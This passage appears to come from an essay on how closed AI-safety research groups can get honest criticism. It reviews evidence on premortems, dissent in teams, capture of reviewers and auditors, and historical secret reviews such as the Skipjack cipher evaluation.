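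The group should also keep a dated copy of its list, so that after two years it can count how many of the actual problems were on it and learn whether its premortems are any good. Miller and Rosenblum (2017) advise differently for government strategy. They worry that news of a premortem could leak to the press or Congress and undermine support, and that participants could use the exercise to water down a plan, so they have held theirs quietly, in a trusted group without a written record. A closed research group has the same reasons for discretion, but it can't make the later comparison without a record.

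### When everyone shares the assumption

Suppose the monitor works and a company installs it, but when it flags a model for deception, the company decides it is a false alarm and carries on. The project would have succeeded by the agenda's definition without making anyone safer. None of the eight researchers wrote down this possibility, because they all assumed a company would act on a warning.

Adding people to a premortem makes it more likely that someone will list a given cause of failure, but only if the people added could think of it. If each of eight researchers has an independent 20% chance of listing a particular cause, there is an 83% chance that at least one will. If the premortem raises each person's chance by the often-cited 30%, to 26%, the group's chance rises to 91%. But if a shared assumption reduces everyone's chance to zero, neither the 30% increase nor adding more people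 who share the assumption will raise the group's chance.

Real cases are rarely that absolute, and having to explain a failure that is assumed to be certain might push people to question what they normally take for granted. Gallop's experiment gives some support for this, since the premortem teams found risks that the original planners had missed. But those teams did not include the planners, so their success supports bringing in new people at least as much as it supports premortems.

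EFCOG recommends adding a "wild card" to the team, someone with broad experience and no direct connection to the project who will challenge how things are done. For the monitor, this could be a former company employee who has watched managers ignore warnings. A closed group would have to show that person its private plans and would still be choosing its own critic, but it could at least choose someone who had never agreed with the agenda.

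## Studies of dissent in working teams

An outsider who has never agreed with an agenda may notice a problem that everyone inside missed, but the group still has to act on it. Laboratory groups usually break up within hours, so experiments provide little evidence about whether criticism changes what people do later. Researchers who survey real teams can study colleagues who have disagreed for months or years. They find that dissent is associated with better work in some teams, but that teams with more conflict perform slightly worse on average.

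### Dissent and innovation

Minority dissent occurs when one or a few team members openly oppose what most of the team thinks. In *Minority Dissent and Team Innovation* (2001), Carsten De Dreu and Michael West studied it in self-managed teams at a postal company and in cross-functional teams from several organisations. Members filled in questionnaires about how often a minority opposed the majority and how much members took part in the team's decisions. De Dreu and West compared the answers with how innovative each team was, counting both having new ideas and putting them into practice as innovation.

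In both studies, teams with more dissent were more innovative, but only if their members took a large part in decisions. De Dreu and West's explanation is that dissent makes people think more widely, as it did in Nemeth's experiments, and participation gives them a chance to get the resulting ideas put into practice. A team whose manager decides everything might have just as many ideas, but few of them would be adopted.

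The two studies covered only a few dozen teams between them, a small sample for showing that one factor matters only when another is present, but finding the same pattern in both makes the result more credible. A follow-up, *Team innovation and effectiveness* (2002), found something similar in 32 teams for reflexivity, a team's tendency to discuss its objectives and methods openly and adapt them. Dissent was associated with innovation only in highly reflexive teams. If the same is true of research groups, one that regularly reconsiders its agenda should get more out of its dissenters than one that hears objections only when somebody happens to raise them.

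*Innovation in top management teams* (2014), a study of 36 such teams, proposes that an inspiring chief executive can make members feel safe enough for the team to turn dissenting opinions into radical innovations. *The creating force of minority dissent* (2008), a review, puts more weight on the people who hear the objection. They have to be willing to think hard about it and care about how the group does, not only about themselves.

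### Loyal and competent critics

Dooley and Fryxell (1999), in *Attaining Decision Quality and Commitment From Dissent*, studied 86 teams that made strategic decisions in US hospitals. They found that dissent had a stronger positive link with decision quality in teams whose members saw one another as loyal, and that it did more for people's support of the decision in teams whose members saw one another as competent.

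The loyalty result is easy to believe. A doctor who suspects that the finance director is protecting a budget can dismiss the director's objection without considering it. Calvert's argument about friendly advisers also supports the result, since an objection is more surprising from someone who wants the plan to succeed. The competence result may mean that people find it easier to support a plan after able colleagues have challenged it.

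An outside reviewer can usually prove competence with a publication record, but loyalty is harder to prove. A closed group would do better to choose someone who is loyal to its aim but not attached to its methods than someone everyone already trusts, who may well share its blind spots. A critic who has spent years trying to reduce risk from AI, and who thinks the group is going about it the wrong way, would qualify. We can't tell from the hospital teams whether a shared aim is enough, though, because Dooley and Fryxell studied loyalty among colleagues who already worked together.

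### Arguments about the work and arguments between people

Most surveys measure conflict in general, not dissent by a minority, and they distinguish two main kinds of conflict. Task conflict is disagreement over the content and goals of the work. Relationship conflict is friction between people, and De Dreu and Weingart's examples are conflicts about personal taste, political preferences and interpersonal style. An objection to a research agenda is task conflict, at least at first.

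Researchers have repeatedly pooled these surveys. De Dreu and Weingart's 2003 meta-analysis did not support the hope that task conflict is good for teams. *The paradox of intragroup conflict* (De Wit, 2013), a thesis chapter based on a 2012 article with Lindred Greer and Karen Jehn, covered 116 studies and had less negative results. The newest and largest analysis, *The Paradox of Team Conflict Revisited* by Yuan, Yin and Sun, covers 268 samples of teams. The table gives the average correlation with team performance, corrected for measurement error.

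| Meta-analysis | Task conflict | Relationship conflict |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | −0.23 | −0.22 |
| 2012 | −0.01 | −0.16 |
| Newest | −0.09 | −0.28 |

A correlation of −0.09 is weak. If conflict and performance both follow a bell curve, a team with more task conflict than average has about a 47% chance of performing better than average. For a team with more relationship conflict than average, the chance is about 41%.

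Results also vary widely around these averages. Yuan and colleagues' estimates imply that task conflict goes with better performance in nearly four settings out of ten. It looked worst in teams doing production and service work, where people mostly need to coordinate on a known routine. It also looked worse for general effectiveness (−0.21) than for innovativeness (0.05, indistinguishable from zero). For decision quality the figure was 0.19, but only eight samples measured it, and the true average could plausibly be anywhere from −0.29 to 0.67. So for the outcomes a research group cares about most, the surveys show neither harm nor benefit from arguing about the work. Relationship conflict was clearly bad for innovativeness (−0.24).

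In de Wit's data, task conflict was slightly good for top management teams (0.09) and bad for teams lower down (−0.21), perhaps because senior people are better at handling disagreement. Yuan and colleagues had many more samples and found no reliable difference, so the founders of a research group shouldn't assume that they are unusually good at handling disagreement.

The two kinds of conflict are hard to keep apart. Their average correlation across de Wit's studies was 0.52, and task conflict did more damage where the correlation was stronger. People can take an objection to their work as an attack on their ability. This is a particular danger with a research agenda, because its author may have spent a career on it, and it is hard to tell someone politely that the whole programme rests on a false assumption.

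Task conflict also had a fairly strong negative correlation with trust inside the team (−0.45). Dooley and Fryxell found dissent most useful where colleagues believed in one another's loyalty, so a long argument might erode the trust that makes dissent useful. The correlation could also arise because people who already distrust each other argue more.

### Disagreement over strategy

Disagreement about a company's strategy is probably the closest business equivalent to disagreement about a research agenda. In *The impact of strategic dissent on organizational outcomes*, Samba, Van Knippenberg and Miller (2018) combined data from 78 articles on such disagreement among top managers. More dissent went with worse decisions and worse company performance. According to Rice Business' *When Conflict Leads to Worse Outcomes*, the researchers expected dissent to help in every article that made a prediction,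 so their hopes are unlikely to explain the result.

Samba and colleagues think dissent does damage by causing managers to fall out with one another and stop sharing information. Rice Business gives the example of a marketing director and an operations director who are at odds and so withhold facts the other needs.

This is the opposite of what Schulz-Hardt and colleagues saw in the laboratory, where groups that disagreed talked for longer and brought up more of what they knew. Different stakes may explain this. Students choosing an airline pilot lose nothing if their candidate is rejected, while a director whose strategy is rejected may lose staff and money. Research groups are probably somewhere in between. A researcher whose project would end under a new agenda has a reason to keep quiet about a result that favours the change. A leader could weaken that reason by promising that people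 will keep their jobs whatever the decision.

Dissent can also go on too long. In *Group Dynamics in Top Management Teams*, Peterson, Owens and colleagues (1998) tested the psychologist Irving Janis's theory of groupthink, in which bad decisions come from close-knit groups agreeing too soon. They studied the top teams of seven Fortune 500 companies, each at a time of success and a time of failure. They used a Q-sort, in which people sort a fixed set of statements by how well each describes a group.

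Janis's theory did fairly well, since failing teams resembled his picture of groupthink and successful ones his picture of careful decision making. But the successful teams were also cohesive and took risks under strong, opinionated leaders, which Janis counted as warning signs. Some failing teams debated until they split into factions. Photonics Media, reporting on Peterson's research, adds that managers at the unsuccessful companies put off crucial decisions and that their fear of personal failure was stronger than their loyalty to the company. A group with plenty of criticism can therefore still do badly if nobody settles the argument.

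The study covers only seven companies, all of them large, so it is closer to a set of careful case histories than to a test. Judgments of success also depend heavily on timing, because a company or a research agenda can look healthy for many years before it fails. Photonics Media's example of a successful company is Kodak, which passed $10 billion in sales in 1981 and developed an early electronic image sensor with 1.4 million pixels. Kodak filed for bankruptcy in 2012, after digital cameras had destroyed most of the market for film.

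### Problems with the survey evidence

Some of these teams may have argued because they were already doing badly, and timing gives some idea of how much this matters. In studies that measured conflict and performance together, Yuan and colleagues' estimates put the average correlation for task conflict at about −0.17. In studies that measured performance later, it was about −0.03, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. (The gap mostly disappeared once they allowed for other differences between the studies, so it may have another cause.)

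Self-ratings are a bigger worry. The average correlation between task conflict and performance was about −0.26 when team members rated their own performance and −0.08 when the measure came from elsewhere, and the gap remained after the same adjustment. People who are pleased with their team probably rate it highly on everything. In a 1975 experiment, the organisational psychologist Barry Staw had groups of students forecast a company's finances, then told each group, at random, that it had done well or badly. Students who were told they had done well remembered their group as more cohesive and more open to change.

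The same bias could make members of successful research groups sincerely remember that anyone could object, whether or not that was true. To find out, a group should record objections as they arise and what it did about each, rather than rely on asking people afterwards.

De Dreu and West's finding is less vulnerable to this problem than a simple correlation would be. Members of an innovative team might well exaggerate how much say everyone had, but it is harder to see why that would link dissent to innovation only in high-participation teams.

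The wording of questions may also matter. Studies that asked about debates and discussions tended to report better results for task conflict than studies that asked about conflicts and disagreements in general, although this difference also faded when Yuan and colleagues considered all the factors together. Surveys of reported conflict cannot easily distinguish a team that agrees from one whose members are afraid to object, because both will report very little conflict. An outsider looking at a closed group would have the same difficulty.

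### Critics who have no part in the decision

Outside reviewers and red teams can usually only advise a group, which then decides without them. None of these studies examined critics in that position. But De Dreu and West found that dissent was not associated with more innovation in teams whose members had little say in decisions, which is a reason to worry that outside critics may have little effect too.

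De Dreu and West measured participation in decisions across the whole team, so their data can't separate the dissenter's influence from that of the people who heard the dissent. Their explanation suggests that the listeners' influence matters at least as much, since they come up with new ideas in response. If so, an outside critic doesn't need a vote. The former AI company employee from the monitor example could tell eight researchers that companies ignore warnings, and one of them might then think of a monitor that also alerts a regulator. That idea has a decent chance of being adopted if the eight choose their agenda together. If the founder chooses the agenda alone, the other seven could all be persuaded and it might still not change.

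Even so, the critic should get to answer the group's reply, for the reason Mill gave. The group could invite the critic to the meeting where it decides, and the decision-maker could respond in writing to each main objection and say what would change their mind. This takes an afternoon or two and gives the critic some influence without a vote.

Giving the critic a vote as well would be a mistake in most cases. Someone who helped choose an agenda shares the blame if it fails, so they have a reason to defend it at the next review. Voting would also make the critic more like a colleague. The group might then listen more closely, as the hospital study suggests, but it would have one fewer independent judge.

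## Studies of reviewers chosen or paid by those they review

A critic who has no vote can still lose independence if the group chooses the critic, pays them and decides whether to invite them back. Capture, the drift of a reviewer's judgment towards the group under review, has several possible causes. A group may pick people who already sympathise with it. Reviewers may hold back because they hope for more work or fear losing access to private material. They may also be friends with the staff, or gradually come to share the staff's assumptions without noticing.

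These mechanisms need different remedies. Paying reviewers from an independent fund, for example, frees them from worrying about the next contract, but it does nothing about reviewers who already agreed with the group. Closed AI groups have had too few outside reviews for anyone to measure capture in them directly, so the evidence comes mostly from studies of peer review at scientific journals and of auditors who check companies' accounts or factories' pollution.

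### Reviewers whom authors suggest

Many journals ask authors to suggest reviewers for their papers. Editors invite some of these people and find other reviewers themselves, so researchers can compare the two groups, often on the same paper.

*Differences in Review Quality and Recommendations for Publication* (Schroter, Tite and colleagues, 2006) compared reviewers suggested by authors with those suggested by editors, using 788 reviews of 329 papers at ten medical journals. Raters who didn't know who had suggested each reviewer scored the reviews on points such as whether they identified the method's weaknesses and supported their comments with evidence. *Are reviewers suggested by authors as good as those chosen by editors?* (Wager, Parkin and Tamber, 2006) used the same scale on pairs of reviews of 100 papers from the publisher BioMed Central. *Author-suggested reviewers rate manuscripts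 much more favorably* (Acuna, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2022) analysed 7,965 neuroscience papers submitted to the journal PLOS ONE in 2011 and 2012.

| | Author-suggested reviewers | Editor-chosen reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Schroter and colleagues: recommended acceptance | 57% | 46% |
| Schroter and colleagues: recommended rejection | 13% | 24% |
| Wager and colleagues, before revision: recommended acceptance | 47% | 35% |
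| Wager and colleagues, before revision: recommended rejection | 10% | 23% |
| Acuna and colleagues: journal accepted the paper (all reviewers of one kind) | 89% | 67% |

Author-suggested and editor-chosen reviewers wrote about equally good reviews. In the ten-journal study, suggested reviewers scored 2.58 out of 5 and editor-chosen ones 2.64, and Wager and colleagues found no significant difference either. PLOS ONE's editors rated the suggested reviewers' work slightly lower, but they knew which reviewers they had chosen. A closed group can therefore learn a good deal from the comments of a reviewer it picked, while an outsider who hears only the verdict should give it less weight. But the rating scale measures how thoroughly a reviewer discussed a paper, not whether the reviewer found its worst flaw.

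The BioMed Central study gives some idea of why the verdicts were kinder. The publisher asked authors not to suggest recent co-authors or people at their own institutions, and it didn't tell reviewers who had suggested them. Some authors ignored the request, and some may have told their nominees that they had suggested them. Still, most of the gap seems more likely to come from authors being good at guessing who will like their work than from gratitude or close friendship.

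Authors are also good at guessing which reviewers will be harsh. PLOS ONE let authors name people they didn't want as reviewers, and editors occasionally invited those people anyway. On a scale of rejection, major revision, minor revision and acceptance, the unwanted reviewers were about 0.8 of a step harsher than editor-chosen reviewers of the same paper, while author-suggested reviewers were only about 0.2 of a step kinder. The 0.8 figure comes from just 42 papers, and an editor who overrode an author's objection may have had a particular reason to. But it suggests that a group's power to veto reviewers could matter more than its power to nominate them.

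The gap in PLOS ONE's acceptance rates may overstate the effect of letting authors suggest reviewers. If the two sets of papers were equally good, about a quarter of those accepted with author-suggested reviewers would have been rejected with reviewers chosen by editors. But the papers may not have been equally good, since the difference in reviewers' scores shrinks by about 40% when comparing reviews of the same paper. The effect could also be larger elsewhere, because PLOS ONE asked reviewers to judge only whether a paper was technically sound. Acuna and colleagues expect a larger effect at journals that also ask whether the work is important, and a review of a research agenda is mostly about importance.

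In *Peer reviews of peer reviews*, Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2025) asked people at NeurIPS 2022, a large machine-learning conference, to rate the quality of reviews. Authors gave higher ratings to reviews that recommended accepting their own papers, even after the researchers controlled for the reviews' length and how other people had rated them. A group that tries to invite back its best reviewers will therefore tend to invite back those who agreed with it, and can end up with lenient reviewers without meaning to.

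Inviting back only the reviewers who endorse a group's plans could quickly change its pool of reviewers. Suppose half of the reviewers are sincere and half are friendly, half of the plans are flawed, and the invented rates from the worked example apply. A sincere reviewer then endorses 50% of plans and a friendly one 82.5%. After three plans, about 82% of the remaining reviewers would be friendly, even if no reviewer had changed how they judge plans.

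### Papers whose authors ran their own review

The Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences (PNAS) let members of the academy choose the reviewers for their own papers, rather than just suggest them. A member who "contributed" a paper this way collected at least two reviews and sent everything to the editorial board for approval. Most other papers went through ordinary peer review.

Rand and Pfeiffer (2009), in *Systematic Differences in Impact across Publication Tracks at PNAS*, compared citations to 2,695 papers that the journal published in 2004 and 2005. By 2009, after adjustment for subject, age and similar factors, contributed papers had about 10% fewer citations than ordinary submissions. The least-cited tenth of contributed papers had about 30% fewer citations than the least-cited tenth of ordinary submissions, but the most-cited tenth had about 10% more than the most-cited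 tenth of ordinary submissions.

Rand and Pfeiffer suggest that members used their privilege both to get weak papers past soft reviewers and to publish groundbreaking work that might have suffered under the usual process. A closed group with an unorthodox agenda would probably put its own work in the second category, but the data can't show that choosing reviewers helped the best papers. Academy members are unusually accomplished scientists, so they might produce more highly cited papers by any route. They may also have sent their strongest work this way for speed, or their weakest because they expected it to get in. The comparison also leaves out rejected papers. EASE's *Publication in PNAS* (2014), a summary of an article in Nature, reports that direct submissions were much less likely to be accepted than members' own papers.

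In a middle route, an author who wasn't a member sent a paper to a member, who then found the reviewers. These papers were cited about as often, on average, as ordinary submissions. This is weak evidence that it helps to have someone other than the authors choose the reviewers, even if the authors choose that person. Rand and Pfeiffer attribute the result partly to the editorial board, which may have screened out the weaker papers.

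### Auditors who want to be hired again

Since 1996, factories with high pollution potential in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to hire private auditors, who measure their emissions in three seasons a year and report to the regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, sent independent engineers to repeat some of the measurements. Auditors had reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, with most readings just below it, but the engineers found that 59% of plants exceeded it. Across all the pollutants, about 29% of auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant was within the limit.

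Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors had presumably never taken all the samples. The rules already required auditors to requalify every two years, barred them from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row and allowed the regulator to strike them off for false reports. Auditors still had an incentive to be lenient, because one with a reputation for leniency could always find another plant to audit.

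Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings of the same company differed more when the agency paid by companies seemed to have more business at stake.

The evidence on financial auditors is less clear. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) reports that companies are more likely to change auditors after a critical report, which gives auditors a reason to avoid writing one. But the paper found only indirect evidence that the fear of dismissal makes audits worse. Many auditors also sold consulting to the companies they audited, and by 1999 non-audit services brought in 66% of the major accounting firms' revenue. Some studies found that high consulting fees biased auditors' judgment, but others disputed this.

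### Reviewers who need access

A reviewer who refuses payment still needs the group's permission to see private material. For someone who studies AI companies, losing that access could be worse than losing a fee, because there are few such companies and they hold much of the evidence.

The journal and auditing studies don't measure how dependence on access affects reviewers. A journal sends its reviewers the whole paper, and the law obliges public companies and Gujarat's factories to let some auditor in. Dependence on access probably affects reviewers much as the hope of repeat business does, but we have no comparable figure for how often it leads them to soften a report. It may also affect which questions they ask, which would be harder to detect than a change in their conclusions. For example, an evaluator could avoid the tests most likely to annoy the company, then report every finding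 honestly.

### Bias that reviewers don't notice

Gujarat's auditors must often have known that their reports were false. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues argue that knowingly false reports are the exception, and that most professionals with a conflict of interest believe their own slanted conclusions. In the process they call moral seduction, people notice evidence for the conclusion they want, look harder for faults in evidence against it, and sincerely deny that their interests influenced them.

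In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) asked 139 auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms to read five difficult cases and decide whether each company's accounts followed the rules. Some auditors imagined that the company had hired them, and others that an outside investor had. The first group approved the accounts 29% of the time, and the second group 21%.

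The difference is modest, and the statistical evidence for it is fairly weak (p = 0.037). But it appeared even though the client was imaginary and nobody stood to gain from approving its accounts. The auditors also had reason to be careful, because they had all recently moved from Arthur Andersen, the firm that collapsed after auditing the fraudulent energy company Enron, and had just signed a consent form with the words "Auditor independence and bias" in its title.

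In a second experiment, members of the public advised either the buyer or the seller of a fictional company. Afterwards they gave the experimenters a private estimate of the company's value, with a bonus for coming close to the $14 million that a panel of experts had settled on. Sellers' advisers estimated $17.6 million on average, and buyers' advisers estimated $9.8 million. The buyers' advisers thought their role had lowered their estimates by about $0.1 million, but those estimates averaged $4.2 million below the experts' figure.

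Some advisers received a flat fee, some earned more if their client got a good price, and some hoped the client would reward them with future business. The private estimates didn't differ significantly between these arrangements, but with only 56 advisers, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Even the advisers on a flat fee were biased.

The hope of future business did change what advisers told their clients. They endorsed the client's valuation outright only 17% of the time, compared with about half the time under the other two arrangements. But two thirds of their revisions advised the client to hold out for an even better price, so the low endorsement rate doesn't show greater independence. A research group could similarly receive plenty of criticism from a reviewer, nearly all of it about how to pursue the existing agenda more ambitiously.

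The evidence that friendship adds to the bias is weak. In a third experiment, some advisers never met their client, some sat beside the client, and some spent a few minutes chatting about their home towns and hobbies. Getting acquainted made no significant difference. Advisers who had never met their client favoured that client's interests by $1.4 million on average, compared with $3.5 million for the others, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.11). A few minutes of small talk is also very different from ten years in the same small field. Acuna and colleagues mention research on grant applications that found favouritism when the reviewer and the applicant came from the same institution, which is closer to the risk in a closed group.

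These advisers had argued for one side before anyone asked for their honest opinion. Outside reviewers don't normally do that, but a reviewer of a closed group usually hears the group's own case first and often hears little else.

Bias may also grow with time. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues cite several studies in which auditors became less independent and made worse decisions the longer they worked with a client. They suggest that this happens gradually. An auditor lets a borderline practice pass one year. The next year the company goes slightly further, and objecting would mean admitting that the earlier decision was wrong. They hypothesise that Arthur Andersen came to approve Enron's accounts this way, but they could not demonstrate it. The same could happen to someone who reviews a research agenda every year. A reviewer who once accepted that a mathematical result about idealised agents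 is relevant to real AI systems may find it awkward to reopen the question after the group has spent three years building on it.

*On the determinants of journal rejection rates*, which covers referees for the Journal of Financial Economics from 1994 to 2020, found that referees who wrote more reports were more likely to recommend acceptance. Referees may become more lenient with experience, but editors may also return more often to lenient referees. Submitting researchers didn't choose these referees, so the study is at most indirect evidence about capture.

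### When the favourable verdict is right

The journal studies show that author-suggested reviewers are more lenient than other reviewers. Whether they are too lenient is unknown, because nobody had an independent measure of which papers deserved to be published. Schroter and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that authors suggest experts who can see why a paper matters. Reviewers chosen by editors may know the specialty but care less about the particular question, or may even want the paper rejected.

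Some of the PLOS ONE data fit this view. Author-suggested reviewers had stronger publication records on average than editor-chosen ones. They were also less likely to agree to review a paper (46% of invitations versus 59%), which would be surprising if they were friends keen to do the author a favour.

Wager and colleagues also found that the difference in verdicts disappeared once the authors had revised their papers. At that stage 65% of author-suggested reviewers and 66% of editor-chosen ones recommended acceptance. Perhaps the suggested reviewers had recognised from the start that the papers' problems were fixable, or perhaps the authors fixed those problems only because the editors' reviewers had insisted on it. Relying entirely on its own nominees would harm a closed group only in the second case, but the harm would be great.

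When only a few dozen people have the expertise to follow the work, a group may know better than any funder who they are, and a critic who misunderstands the agenda wastes everyone's time. Defenders of auditors who also sold consulting similarly argued that close involvement with a client helped auditors understand its complicated accounts. A sympathetic expert's objection can also be especially informative, as Calvert argued. These are reasons to let a group nominate reviewers, but someone else can still make the final choice.

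### Remedies and how well they worked

The best test of a remedy is the randomised trial that Duflo and colleagues ran with Gujarat's regulator. They took 473 plants and changed the audit system for about half of them:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central pool paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the cost of a proper audit.
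3. Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers', and ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees.

False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, from roughly 29% of readings to 5%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly for plants in the new system than for their ordinary clients, so the improvement came from the arrangements rather than from hiring more honest firms.

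The plants also polluted less, with emissions averaging 0.21 standard deviations lower than those of the other plants. The difference falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the most extreme readings are capped. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed.

Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. They argue that the parts depend on one another, because a plant could bribe even a randomly assigned auditor if nobody repeated the measurements, and auditors would still gain from a reputation for leniency without random assignment. There is some evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped in its own right. The pollution levels they reported jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when it began, although that comparison wasn't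 randomised.

Random assignment and central payment would be fairly easy to copy. A funder could keep a list of qualified reviewers, draw one at random for each agenda and pay a fixed fee whatever the verdict. Repeat measurements are harder to adapt. Two engineers measuring the same chimney should get nearly the same number, but two honest reviewers of an agenda may disagree completely. A second reviewer could still check whether the first had described the evidence accurately and left out any serious problem. Paying reviewers for accuracy is harder still, because it may take ten years to find out who was right.

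It also matters whether a reviewer is lying or mistaken. Gujarat's auditors could report the truth by taking a sample and writing down the result, so paying them for accuracy gave them a reason to do it. The advisers in the 2010 experiments also earned more for accuracy but were still biased, apparently because they believed their own estimates. Reviewers' bias about a research agenda is probably more like the advisers' bias. If so, choosing different reviewers will help more than changing how they are paid.

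In the 2010 experiment with professional auditors, some of them worked out the correct accounting before judging the company's. Forming their own view first made no significant difference. Disclosing a conflict of interest may make bias worse. *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions* (Church and Kuang, 2009) describes earlier research in which it did, because advisers who had admitted their interest felt freer to act on it.

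Publishing reviews or reviewers' names doesn't solve the problem either. According to Acuna and colleagues, Bornmann and Daniel (2010), in *Do Author-Suggested Reviewers Rate Submissions More Favorably than Editor-Suggested Reviewers?*, studied 552 papers at a journal where authors and reviewers exchange comments in public, and found that author-suggested reviewers were still more favourable. In the ten-journal study, the gap was larger at the BMJ, which told authors who had reviewed their papers, than at journals that kept reviewers anonymous. The BMJ estimate is very imprecise and the journals differed in other ways, but a reviewer whose name the group will see has an extra reason to be polite.

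An independent decision-maker can correct for some leniency. In the ten-journal study, editors' decisions matched the harsher side in 69 of the 106 cases where the two kinds of reviewer disagreed. *Retrospective analysis of the quality of reports by author-suggested and non-author-suggested reviewers* found that at two journals the other reviewers' recommendations predicted the final decision better than those of author-suggested reviewers. Editors at PLOS ONE evidently didn't correct for all of the leniency, since acceptance rates there still differed widely. A closed group seldom has anyone in the editor's position, because the people who receive the review usually also decide what to do about it.

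In a dispute over auditing, a critic named Nelson argued for collecting more data before changing the system. Bazerman, Moore and colleagues (2006), in *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated*, replied that doing nothing was the greater risk. Journals have mostly changed their rules without running trials. PLOS ONE stopped taking authors' suggestions of reviewers in 2014. PNAS gradually tightened its rules for members, and according to The Scholarly Kitchen's *PNAS Tighter Editorial Policy Improves NAS Papers* (2016), members' papers then began to perform more like other submissions. The tighter rules may have caused this, but without a comparison group, other changes at the journal could also explain it.

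Including a reviewer the group would rather avoid may also help, judging by the PLOS ONE data, though nobody has properly tested this. Panels that mixed author-suggested and editor-chosen reviewers accepted 79% of papers. When a mixed panel also included at least one reviewer the authors had asked the journal not to use, the rate was 69%, close to the 67% for panels that editors had chosen entirely. There were only 51 such papers, and they may have been weaker than the rest. But a closed group could easily try this by giving a funder one list of reviewers it would like and another of reviewers it would object to, and asking the funder to pick one from each.

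## Historical cases of confidential review in secret government research

When a government declassifies secret research, outsiders can sometimes check whether its reviewers were right. The journal studies didn't allow this for lenient verdicts, because they couldn't show whether such a verdict was wrong.

Four American cases are worth comparing. In 1993, five cryptographers reviewed Skipjack, a secret cipher designed by the National Security Agency (NSA). In 1943, the Lewis committee reviewed the atomic bomb programme at Los Alamos. The US nuclear weapons laboratories have reviewed one another's work for decades. In 2012, a federal board met in private and reversed its advice on two papers about H5N1 bird flu.

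| | Skipjack | Lewis committee | Weapons laboratories | H5N1 board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the reviewers | An agency promoting the cipher | The general in charge | Mostly the laboratories | The US government |
| What they saw | The full design and the NSA's account of its own tests | The whole programme | Classified designs and data | Both papers, unpublished data and a classified briefing |
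| What they could say in public | Their conclusions, but not the design | Nothing at the time | Very little | Their recommendation and reasons, but not the briefing |
| What changed | Nothing in the cipher | Engineering started sooner and the staff grew | Better assessments and cheaper repairs, by the National Academies' account | The board recommended full publication |
| Later evidence | The cipher held, but the system around it had a flaw | Good advice on engineering, but the plan for plutonium failed | No nuclear tests since 1992 | Still inconclusive |

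### The Skipjack cipher

In April 1993 the US government announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt phone calls but still let police with legal authority listen in. The chip encrypted each call with an algorithm called Skipjack and sent the call's key in an encrypted field that only the government could decrypt. The NSA kept Skipjack's design secret, so the President offered outside experts access to it and asked them to report publicly.

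The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which was promoting the chip, invited 11 experts, and six declined. Some of the five who accepted had close ties to the government or the project. Ernest Brickell worked at Sandia, a government weapons laboratory, and Stephen Kent already knew some of the NSA's classified ciphers. David Maher was working on an AT&T telephone device that used the chip, and the government had agreed to buy many of them. There is no sign that any of the five softened their findings, but someone sceptical of the chip would probably have chosen different reviewers.

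*SKIPJACK Review Interim Report* (Brickell, Denning and colleagues, 1993) describes a review of the Skipjack cipher by five outsiders. They first met on 21 June, heard from the cipher's designer and the head of the NSA's evaluation team, and published on 28 July. A full evaluation would have taken many years of work, and five people could do at most about half a person-year in those five weeks. They therefore mostly reviewed how the NSA had designed the cipher and red-teamed it internally. Dozens of NSA staff had tried to break it, many for at least a year.

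The panel members also ran their own tests on an NSA computer, with help from NSA staff. Dorothy Denning asked Martin Hellman, a Stanford cryptographer who wasn't on the panel, to suggest tests, which is an easy way to get ideas from someone who can't see the work.

The panel concluded that for the next 30 to 40 years there was no significant risk of anyone breaking Skipjack by trying every key. Readers could check the arithmetic. Skipjack's key was 24 bits longer than that of DES, the standard civilian cipher, so if computing costs halve every 18 months, it would take 36 years for the cost of trying every Skipjack key to fall to what it then was for DES. The panel also found no significant risk of a shortcut, and said that Skipjack would remain strong even if its design became public. Readers had to trust the panel on these points, and the panel relied heavily on the NSA.

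The government published Skipjack's design on 24 June 1998, after abandoning Clipper. About a week later, *Cryptanalysis of SkipJack-3XOR in 2^20 time using 2^9 chosen plaintexts* (Biham, Biryukov and colleagues, 1998) described an attack on a version of Skipjack that left out 3 of its 320 XORs, which are simple operations for combining bits. The attack took about a million steps, whereas trying every key would take about a trillion trillion. In 1999, Biham, Biryukov and Adi Shamir published an attack on 31 of the cipher's 32 rounds that was faster than trying every key.

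Neither attack broke the full cipher, so the panel's conclusion held, but nobody reading it would have guessed how narrow the margin was. The secrecy rules barred foreign nationals from seeing Skipjack, so Biham and Shamir, who both worked in Israel, couldn't have served on the panel. They were among the people best qualified to look for a weakness, having introduced differential cryptanalysis, one of the methods of attack the panel considered, to the open research literature.

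### The flaw outside the cipher

In 1994, Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, found a more damaging flaw in the system that gave the government access, without seeing Skipjack's design. Blaze (2011) recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* that NSA staff handed over sample cards containing a related chip, suggested looking for interesting applications, and agreed that Blaze could publish the results.

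The receiving chip would decrypt a message only if the locked field passed a check. Blaze (1994), in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard*, explained how to get around this check, which was only 16 bits long. A made-up field had a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing, so a user could keep submitting made-up fields to their own chip until it accepted one, then send it in place of the real one. The user would still have Skipjack's strong encryption, but the government couldn't recover the key.

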